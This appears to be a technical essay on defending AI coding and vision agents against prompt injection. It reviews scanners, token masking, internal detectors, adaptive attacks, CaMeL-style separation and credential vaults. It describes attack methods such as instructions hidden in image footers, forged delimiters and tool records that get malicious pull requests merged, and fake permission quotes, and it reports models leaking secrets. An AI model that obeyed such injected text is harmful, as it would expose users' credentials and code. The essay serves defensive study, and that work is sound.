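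A classifier then has to judge the extracted words, and simple classifiers do this badly. Nearly every match in Nakibly and Babo's phrase search was a false alarm. Of the 116 false alarms, 53 were ordinary English containing phrases such as "return exactly" or "new instructions", 29 were security reports or discussions quoting an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to stop attacks.

Interface designs would be even harder to inspect. A sign-in page normally contains commands such as "Enter your password" or "Copy your recovery key", and a payload's wording may differ from these only in addressing the model instead of the user.

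More sophisticated classifiers also have trouble detecting attacks that don't sound like attacks. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites the WAInjectBench benchmark, in which existing detectors did substantially worse against attacks on web agents that contained no explicit instruction or visible disturbance. Ghostcommit's harmless-sounding rule in AGENTS.md would be hard to detect for the same reason.

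### A second model as inspector

A vision-language model can inspect an image without a separate OCR step. It can read slanted text and consider whether an instruction makes sense where it appears. For example, a sentence about copying configuration values is out of place in the footer of a mock-up, even if none of its words is suspicious.

An injection can also work on the inspector. If the inspector has no tools and no access to secrets, the worst it can do is label a dangerous file safe. A small, cheap inspector may be unable to read a faint line of text that the agent can read. Using a copy of the agent's own model avoids this problem, but the same injections are likely to work on both.

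ASSET, the research group behind Ghostcommit, built a scanner of this kind for GitHub. According to Hyrax, it looks for invisible characters, analyses the shape of the code, and uses Google's open model Gemma 4 to examine the convention files and any embedded images. It runs on a single graphics card with 4 GB of memory, so most projects could afford it.

ASSET tested the scanner on 80 unseen pull requests. The scanner caught 49 of the 50 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 30 legitimate contributions. This is a strong result for such a small model, and it suggests that a scanner that opens the image can usually recognise the payload.

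The test was too small to establish how often the scanner would disturb ordinary work. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms in 30 legitimate contributions is $(1-f)^{30}$. That chance stays above 5% for any rate up to

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

By the same standard, one miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The same group also designed both the attack and the scanner, and Hyrax doesn't explain how much the 50 attacks differed from the original Ghostcommit. If they were close variants, the scanner might do worse against attacks designed by other people.

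### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still overwhelm a project, because nearly all contributions are harmless. Suppose a code-hosting service receives 100,000 contributions, of which 10 are attacks, and its scanner catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The number of false alarms is

$$0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}000,$$

so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. At two minutes each, a person would need more than 33 hours to check them. Reviewers who find nothing in alarm after alarm will probably start to dismiss them, and may then dismiss one of the 10. At a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, the most that ASSET's test allows, there would be about 9,500 false alarms.

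The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. To be 95% confident of that rate, developers would also need a far larger test, in which the scanner checks roughly 30,000 legitimate contributions without a false alarm.

Real attacks may be much rarer than in this example. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden-text attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack. They ran into this problem in their own study, where they rejected nearly all the attack labels that a language model had assigned.

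A quick check for hidden text before running the classifier greatly reduces false alarms. Only 3.4% of the items in the survey contained hidden text after routine software markers were removed, so a classifier that examined only those items would raise about 1,100 false alarms per attack instead of 33,000, at the same error rate. No equally good first check exists for pictures, because images with words in them are normal in software projects.

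Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, claims a false-alarm rate of 0.03% for its pull-request scanner. At that rate, the example would produce about 30 false alarms, which one person could check in an hour. But the scanner looks for malicious code, not for instructions to a model, and Datadog describes its data as hundreds of pull requests. A single false alarm among several hundred would exceed 0.1%, so the figure must be calculated in some other way. Datadog credits the low rate partly to tuning its dataset and adding exceptions for safe patterns, which may not carry over to other projects.

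The base rate is less of a problem if an alarm doesn't require a person's attention. A harness could respond to a suspicious image by leaving it out and continuing with the text, or by running that one session without access to the .env file. Most of the 1,000 false alarms would then cause little disruption. For the sign-in page, removing access to the .env file is better because the task depends on the mock-up.

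### Masking visual tokens inside the model

The scanners described so far would probably miss an image whose pixels an attacker has computed to force a particular output, because the image contains no words. One remedy is to disrupt the computed pattern. DiffPure adds noise to the image and has a diffusion model remove it, which removes the attacker's small changes too. This process also degrades fine print. A model given a DiffPure-cleaned wine list gave the total for two bottles as $233.98 instead of $249.98.

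In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from the wine list in their evaluation of DiffPure and propose a more selective method, gradient token masking. The method is based on an experiment in which they replaced a short run of an attack image's visual tokens with zeros and moved that gap along the sequence. The attack still worked with the gap at most positions but broke down at a few narrow ones. Although the altered pixels cover the whole picture, the attack evidently depends on a small number of tokens.

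To find those tokens, the method runs the model up to the point where it is about to choose the first word of its answer. At that point, the model's last layer holds a vector, $h_1$. The software then calculates how strongly the length of $h_1$ would react to a slight change in each visual token $e_j$:

$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \right\rVert_2 .$$

The method sets the 5% of visual tokens with the highest scores to zero, and the model answers from the remaining tokens and the user's unchanged text. It cleans every image this way, so it doesn't have to decide whether an image is an attack.

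Scoring each token by its effect on the probability of the first word would fail when the attacker's text begins with a word the model would have used anyway, such as "I", because the attack then has almost no effect on that probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as a calculation over the attacker's entire text. The proof assumes, among other things, that the direction that pushes the model towards the rest of that text is roughly the direction of $h_1$, and an attack may not satisfy this assumption.

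The new score reduces this weakness but leaves most of it. In the paper's test, when the first word matched, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded with the new score, compared with 30.9% with the more obvious one. When the first word differed, both scores cut success to 0.9%.

They tested the method on three small open models: Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-Vision and LLaVA-1.5. One set of attacks, called VMA, fits each image to a single request, with goals such as hijacking the answer or breaching privacy. Another set uses Bailey and colleagues' image hijacks, which work for many requests. The table gives attack success rates.

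| Attack | No defence | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL, average of five goals | 90.5% | 0% |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision, average of five goals | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5, average of five goals | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Image hijack, exact sentence, changes of up to 32 steps | 100% | 0.9% |
| Image hijack, leak of the user's text, changes of up to 32 steps | 100% | 0% |
| Image hijack, exact sentence, in a moving patch of 320 pixels | 48.2% | 13.6% |

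The leak in the fifth row is the command that emails the user's words to the attacker, so the method stopped the image attack most relevant to leaking secrets.

It is also fast, increasing the average answer time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, compared with 7.22 for DiffPure. Memory use rose from 15.7 to 17.0 GiB. The paper's appendix reports a noticeable loss of ordinary ability, although its main text claims virtually none. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, and its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8% on a test of very small objects in large photographs. A company would have to accept this loss on every image to stop an attack that most of its users may never encounter.

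The method needs the model's weights, which is a reasonable requirement because computed images mainly endanger products that run open models. Zhang and colleagues direct it only at computed changes, not at written instructions. In the mock-up, the footer occupies about 15 of 2,691 visual tokens, and the method would remove about 135. Those might include the footer, but they might also include the label on the "Sign in" button, because a plainly written sentence has no particular reason to rank above the other words on the page.

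### What internal detectors respond to

Other methods leave the input unchanged and look inside the model for signs of an attack. They assume that an injection changes the model's internal vectors in a recognisable way before the model answers. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, asked what these detectors respond to. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B.

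Each model received 2,000 text injections and 1,000 harmless prompts. The researchers grouped the injections by how the model responded; Qwen followed 800 and Gemma followed 569. For each detector, they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | What it measures | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Qwen: attacks that failed | Gemma: attacks that succeeded | Gemma: attacks that failed |
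|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the prompt resembles known injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Whether attack-related concepts are active | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Whether attention shifts away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | Whether outside text resembles a system prompt | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
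| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just encountered an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three detectors were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey propose that a model can recognize an injection as suspicious, which may help it refuse. A detector that picks up this recognition then gives its highest scores to failed attacks. Attention Tracker instead measures whether the outside text is drawing the model away from its task, which is a more direct sign of harm.

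Their examples make this plausible. One failed attack was a demand that Qwen ignore all its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. One successful attack was an internal note in a support ticket about travel expenses, with a request for administrator addresses instead of a summary. Qwen supplied some likely addresses with default passwords. The note did more harm than the demand, even though it looks much less like a textbook injection.

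The difference might come from the wording of the attacks rather than from their influence. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that the successful and failed injections were different texts and may also have differed in length or source. They also changed some of the detectors to fit their test, so a low score doesn't mean the original method is poor. Their version of J-Lens uses part of the model's answer, so it couldn't block an attack before the answer begins.

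Other cited work does support the distinction between noticing an injection and resisting it. In the BASIS study, a detector trained to notice injections did so perfectly across six models, but it predicted which ones would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A detector trained directly on success reached 0.953. In another study, Qwen3-8B explicitly identified the risk but still failed to defend against it in 47% of 634 cases that a probe had flagged.

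Even the best AUROC here is modest when attacks are rare. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts both followed bell curves of equal width, Attention Tracker, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen, would catch about half of the successful attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. PIShield, with 0.637, would catch about 3%. The real scores may follow other curves. A company considering such a detector should ask for its catch rate at a stated false-alarm rate, since the AUROC alone doesn't give one. The tests also used only text, so they don't show how these signals respond to words in a picture.

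### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Nearly all of these results come from running a defence on a fixed set of collected attacks and counting the failures. Many security researchers object that this overstates protection, because a real attacker can learn about the defence and change the attack.

Fixed test sets can also make a detector look better than it is. If the attacks are longer than the harmless prompts, or come from a different collection, a detector can score well by recognising the length or the collection. Gupta and Tembey cite one study in which such shortcuts could explain a detector's near-perfect result on agents that use screenshots. In another study, detectors did much worse on attacks from a dataset they had not been trained on.

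Zhang and colleagues tested their masking method on Qwen2-VL against jailbreak images made by an attacker who knew how the masking worked. When images could be changed by up to 32 steps per colour value, masking cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 82.7% to 0.9%. The adaptive attacker applied the masking at every step of the search and optimised whatever remained, which raised the success rate to 19.1%. With changes of up to 64 steps, adapting to the masking raised it from zero to 31.8%.

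The defence still helped, since without it the same kind of attack succeeded in 68.2% of cases at the larger limit. But an estimate based on the fixed images alone would have been far too optimistic. The adaptive search also stopped after 1,000 steps, and a longer search might succeed more often.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, applied the same idea to published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Many had let very few attacks through in their original tests. The paper adapted its attacks to each defence and defeated most of them. For the scanners described here, this means that a success rate against older attacks is closer to a best case than to a forecast. Hyrax reports no adaptive test of ASSET's scanner.

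Defenders can argue that a filter is useful even if some attacks get past it. The 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found used ordinary HTML comments, and most projects will face attackers who copy a known trick before they face any who optimise an attack against their particular scanner.

A filter can also increase the number of attempts a determined attacker needs. Chen and colleagues' search needed a median of more than 500 variants to find an image that worked on Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose one variant in 500 fools the agent, one in 50 gets past the filter, and the two are independent. The attacker then needs about 25,000 attempts instead of 500.

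That multiplication holds only if the attacker is guessing. Someone who can run the scanner privately can use its responses to guide the search, as the adaptive attacks did, and may need far fewer attempts. A project is therefore better protected if outsiders can't test its scanner's exact settings and if new accounts can submit only a limited number of contributions. Neither measure helps the developer with the mock-up, because the designer only needs to get one picture past her scanner and may have already tested it on a copy of the same product.

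## Keeping untrusted inputs away from authority and secrets

A payload that gets past every filter does harm only if the model follows it and can reach something worth taking. Developers can train the model to refuse injected instructions, or design the system so that obeying them does little damage. Many security researchers trust system design more because they believe no model will reliably ignore every injected instruction. They argue that the model receives instructions and data in one sequence, that any content allowed to inform an answer can also change it, and that attackers can retry and adapt.

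### Orders and data in one sequence

The role tags that mark who wrote what are only more tokens in the model's input. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose a detector receives one vector from inside the model and has to decide whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate any detector can reach is

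$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of vector have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time.

The vectors for trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap at the model's input, because a word like "write" has the same vector whoever wrote it. Across three tokenisers, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary user messages. In deeper layers, each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. They add that training covers a finite number of wordings, while an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways. They conclude that no defence inside the shared sequence can guarantee that an unusual encoding won't change which tools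 the model uses.

But a defence can still work without a guarantee. The proof shows that training cannot guarantee how the model will behave on a wording it hasn't seen, but its next step, that the behaviour will be wrong, doesn't follow. In the paper's own test, two small open models refused all five kinds of injection.

The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted content separately, or that let an outside program decide whether to approve tool calls. Pant and colleagues argue that it doesn't apply to ASIDE either, because this design gives instructions and data different vectors from the first layer onward, and an attacker can't forge the difference.

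Image attacks suggest that a model has to learn what it may do with content from each source, as well as where the content came from. The harness can identify exactly which positions in the sequence hold visual tokens, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that image vectors were unlike text vectors. Yet Chen and colleagues used words in a picture to get GPT-5.5 to make the attacker's tool call in 47% of cases.

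### Content that informs an answer can change it

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating data from instructions misses many attacks. In their example, someone emails to request a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no instruction to the model, and it is an attack only if the approval is fake. An agent will pay fraudsters if it believes such statements and refuse genuine refunds if it ignores them.

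Their formal version compares two situations in which the agent has identical evidence, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. The agent must act with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $p$ and blocks the genuine request with probability $1-p$, so reducing either error increases the other.

One test used an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for a summary, and an attacking model tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a reply. The attacking model had three runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best emails also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini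 3 Pro.

Verification is the main answer to this argument, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. Checking a digital signature or company record, or asking the user, can distinguish a true claim from a false one, and the theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist. Clear limits from the user also help. In another test, an email thread contained a permitted request and a request to send an outside message that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of scenarios, but in none once the user had stated that such messages needed her approval.

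The argument is also weaker for secrets. The developer wants the mock-up to determine the page's labels and colours, and a designer could reasonably note on it that the page needs the login service's address. But there is hardly ever a good reason to let a freelancer's picture determine whether the database password goes into the code, so a fixed rule against this would block almost nothing useful.

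### Attackers can retry and adapt

Small chances add up over repeated attempts, as they did over repeated sessions in the Ghostcommit example. If a defence lets through only 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Somebody who can open a hundred issues in a project would therefore probably get past it.

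Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack in a given scenario often resists the next. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Assuming independence therefore overstates the effect of repetition, but the measured rate still rose more than tenfold.

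Attackers can also learn from their failures. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of adaptive attacks mentioned in the previous section, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. Their success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, so the result shows that these defences can fail, but not how often ordinary attackers would defeat them.

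Defenders can make retries harder by logging failed tool calls. David C advises this because an attacker who is still refining an attack is likely to cause some failures. Logging works less well against the designer, who sends the developer one picture and can practise elsewhere.

### Marking and training

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The application can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between its words or encode the whole passage, and it tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. When Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting on the AgentDojo benchmark, as few as 1% of standard attacks succeeded, but an adaptive search succeeded in more than 95% of cases. Competition participants found another 265 successful attacks.

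Attackers often present their task as a step the user's task requires, such as a security check before posting a message. Marking the text as untrusted doesn't show whether the step is genuine.

With StruQ, short for structured queries, the application puts the instruction and the data into separate fields marked by reserved delimiters, which it removes from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Developers also train the model on examples in which the data field contains an order and the correct answer ignores it. StruQ was among the 12 defences, and the adaptive attacks defeated all of them.

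Instruction-hierarchy training extends the idea to the full ranking of system prompt, user and tool output. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and notes that researchers tested it mainly on models that were not part of working agents.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 standard injections against an agent based on GPT-5.2 whose only defence was the model's own training. Only 0.2% succeeded.

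Training on familiar attacks can also make a model more likely to act on false claims of permission and less likely to report injections. SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked it to summarise emails that falsely claimed the assistant had permission to reply. SecAlign replied to 88.2% of them, and the original model replied to 54.0%. When asked to report suspicious emails from a collection of known injections, SecAlign flagged 54.6% and the original flagged 89.8%. The researchers suspect that the training suppressed reactions to typical injection patterns without improving the model's judgement about what the user had allowed.

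Marking is harder to define for an image. The harness can put delimiters around the mock-up's visual tokens, but it can't put one between the "Sign in" button and the footer without first finding the footer. It can't encode the picture either, because the agent couldn't copy the design from a scrambled mock-up. It can only mark the whole picture as untrusted, but the agent must still use most of the words in it.

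Images have one advantage for defenders, because a delimiter drawn in a picture produces visual tokens, not the reserved token that the harness uses. This may be weak protection, since Choi and colleagues found that models often accept imperfect imitations of delimiters in text, though they didn't test drawn ones.

A harness could also rank an attached picture below the message it came with, so that the footer no longer has the developer's authority. For this to work, the model's training would have to include pictures with injected instructions, paired with answers that use the design and ignore the instructions.

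### Injection results in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Some now include success rates for prompt injection, and the test conditions matter as much as these rates. The table gives Anthropic's results for three models from 2026, as TechFeed and VentureBeat report them.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark of 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
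| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |

Anthropic worked with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing to develop the benchmark in the first two rows. It contains 1,130 attacks on coding, tool use and the control of graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become almost impossible to attack successfully.

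According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic tested its own model in its own software, so the result may not hold in another company's harness.

The gap between Opus 4.6's results on the coding and graphical tests shows that a single figure for a model can be misleading. An agent that controls a graphical interface typically works from screenshots, so the higher figure, from the graphical tests, may be closer to the mock-up case, even though the developer is using a coding agent.

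Part of a product's resistance to prompt injection comes from safeguards around the model. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. Anthropic considered even a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates attacks by route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into the chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks reach a coding agent. A less favourable result for Google comes from the external benchmark on which Opus 4.5 reached 63%, where models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack rates as high as 92%.

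### One model plans, another reads

The designs in this part accept that a model may obey the payload, and they limit the consequences. In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the agent's work between two models. The planner has the tools and never receives untrusted content, which goes instead to a reader, or quarantined model, that has no tools.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and its tags and allows or denies it.

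In the mock-up example, the planner receives the developer's request but not the picture. It might write this plan:

```
picture = open_image("mockup.png")
design  = ask_reader(picture, "list labels, colours, layout")
address = read_setting("LOGIN_ADDRESS")
page    = ask_reader(design, address, "write the page")
write_file("sign-in.html", page)
```

When the reader lists the design's contents, it may copy the order in the footer into its answer. The interpreter stores that answer as a value and never gives it to the planner, so the order can't add a step to the plan. The reader may also follow the order when it writes the page, but the only setting it has received is the login address, which the finished page needs anyway.

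The tags matter if a less careful planner gives the reader the whole .env file. The reader could then follow the footer's instructions and put the database password into a comment. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the same failure in email. A plan gives the reader a user's private notes and a stranger's message, and has it write a reply. An injection in the message makes the reader quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends to the stranger, even though the injection added no tool call.

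With CaMeL's tags, anything the reader produces from the .env file inherits the restriction on who may read that file. A policy can then stop the interpreter from writing the result to a page that the shop will publish. In the email case, the paper proves that no message reaches the stranger, however the reader behaves. The attacker can still learn something if they can see the contents of refused requests, for example in a public log. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

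The guarantee applies only to what the policy restricts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy requires the subject and body of the outgoing message to come from trusted sources but allows an untrusted address, so a false address could still redirect the message. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies such attacks as content-only manipulation because they keep the planned actions and change only the data passed to those actions.

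If a coding agent's harness treats a stranger's AGENTS.md as trusted guidance and gives it to the planner, the attacker can write part of the plan. CaMeL would then enforce that plan, including the attacker's part.

The separation also makes the agent less flexible. *Learning to Inject* (2026) raises this objection against all designs that plan before reading. Suppose the mock-up includes a button for signing in by text message. The planner hasn't seen the picture, so the plan has no step for connecting a messaging service. Letting the planner read the design and revise the plan would solve this, but it would also expose the planner to the footer.

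Papers disagree about how much this defence reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. Choi and colleagues measured a much larger loss: their agent completed 36.5% of 96 ordinary tasks in CaMeL's strict mode, compared with 86.5% without a defence. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, as when an untrusted value decides which step runs next, and Choi and colleagues had added policies for the agent's final answer. A less strict setup would presumably complete more tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) notes that CaMeL also takes longer to run, because the planner may have to rewrite a faulty program and the reader adds model calls.

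### False data without an order

Choi and colleagues used these tests to study a different attack, which they call agent data injection. The attacker gives the model false data that looks as if it came from a trusted tool, but no instructions.

Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, such as the author's name that GitHub attaches to a comment, and $D_U$ the untrusted data, such as the comment's text. The attacker can add a string $a$ only to $D_U$. In an ordinary injection, the model $M$ responds as if $a$ were part of the instructions:

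$$M(I, D_T, D_U \oplus a) \approx M(I \oplus a, D_T, D_U).$$

In agent data injection, it responds as if $a$ were part of the trusted data:

$$M(I, D_T, D_U \oplus a) \approx M(I, D_T \oplus a, D_U).$$

To do this, the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one field from the next. For example, an email's text might contain what looks like the end of that email and the start of another from a colleague. A conventional program accepts only exact punctuation, but models also accept approximations. In tests with JSON, a common data format, the attack succeeded on six models 31% to 43% of the time using escaped quotation marks, which a conventional program reads as plain text.

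In one demonstration, a developer asked an agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code was safe. The pull request's description contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code, followed by harmless code. The agent reviewed the harmless code and merged the real, malicious version. The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default all three asked for approval before merging, but the reasons they gave the user came from the forged record. An approval step is therefore much weaker if the user relies on the agent's explanation.

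The next table shows the results of 108 such attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.2. A dash means the paper's text gives no figure.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, an input classifier | 50.0% | – |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that reviews the agent's actions | 45.4% | – |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before reading | 40.7% | – |
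| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL in normal mode | 23.1% | – |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary injections succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases in every row, so a defence can do well on the usual benchmarks and still let through half of these attacks. VentureBeat reports that Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck together cut the success rate of ordinary injections on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, but neither made much difference against these attacks. AlignmentCheck looks for actions that depart from the user's request, and here the agent carries out the request but uses the wrong data.

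CaMeL's normal mode did poorly partly because a programming error dropped the tags when the reader extracted values, so untrusted data passed as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. The error shows that the guarantee also depends on the code that implements it.

A false detail in the mock-up could do similar harm without imitating any tool output. If the picture labelled an attacker's server as the login service, the agent might build a form that sends every visitor's password there. This attack doesn't give the agent an instruction or expose the project's own secrets. The shop could prevent it by allowing forms to send data only to addresses taken from its configuration.

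### Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

A model can't reveal a secret that it never receives. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a chatbot whose system prompt contained an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacking program sent the chatbot ten requests per round and used the responses to improve the next round. Both programs ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. A leak score of 0.9 out of 1 counted as critical.

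| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's input | 84 |
| Labels that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Checking the output for text from the system prompt | None in 500 |
| All of these together | None in 500 |

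The study covered nine configurations. With no defence, the chatbot leaked everything within the first 25 rounds. With every defence except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but never more than a minor part of the prompt. The ranking labels, which the paper calls an instruction hierarchy, are only words in the prompt, so the result doesn't measure instruction-hierarchy training.

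The results show how much retries matter. With rules placed before and after the input, only a fragment of the instructions had leaked after 25 rounds, but the defence failed almost completely at round 277. Without an added defence, newer models with their normal safety settings also leaked all three secrets. GPT-5.4 reached full disclosure within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 to reach its highest score.

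The output check's record of no leaks in 15,000 attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because the check blocked answers containing the secrets in their original form and the scoring software searched for the same strings. A secret written in base64, or as numbers as in Ghostcommit, would have passed the check and been scored as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded output can evade the matching. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing, and the paper recommends its product. Their advice to keep secrets out of prompts is still sound, because it doesn't depend on how well the output check works.

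The sign-in page needs only the login address, so the developer can put that in a separate file and run the agent under an account that can't open .env. The restriction has to cover shell commands as well as the agent's file-reading tool, or the agent can get around it as Antigravity did. If the agent needs a database to test the page, she can give it one with invented customers and a separate password.

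David C recommends that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The freelance designer has no right to read the shop's passwords, so an agent that has opened the designer's picture shouldn't have that right either. The rule is strict, since a project's agent reads material from many strangers, but it doesn't require anybody to detect the payload.

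Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a secret leaks. A key that expires after an hour would be useless to an attacker who finds it in published code the next day. Expiry would help less against thefts like Guan's, in which the agent posts the key in a comment that the attacker can read immediately.

Some tasks require a credential, for example to fetch data from a private service. A vault can use the credential on the agent's behalf without putting it in the agent's context. The agent names a connection, such as "GitHub", and software outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the request, but only if the request goes to that connection's registered address.

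On 27 September 2026 Kenney and colleagues tested their company's vault with 16 probes in two experiments, each with one connection. With the GitHub connection, a request to GitHub succeeded although the agent's code contained no key. They did not find the key in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request as the code had prepared it. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. Requests to an unrelated service failed for lack of a credential, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub key there.

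All 16 probes had the expected security outcome, but a connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in the request's header and the service expected it in the URL. Nothing leaked, but a developer whose connection fails may be tempted to paste the key into the chat instead.

The vault's own makers chose the sixteen probes, which check basic functions. They ran no prompt-injection benchmark and didn't test redirects, which could carry a request from the registered address to another one. On a scale up to 25, they estimate that the vault lowers the risk from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt, but only from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions.

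These two risks remain high because an attacker doesn't need the key if the agent will use it for them. An injected instruction could make the agent copy private code into a public issue through a GitHub connection, and the vault would authenticate each request. The developer can prevent this by giving the connection permission to read the shop's code but not to post anything.
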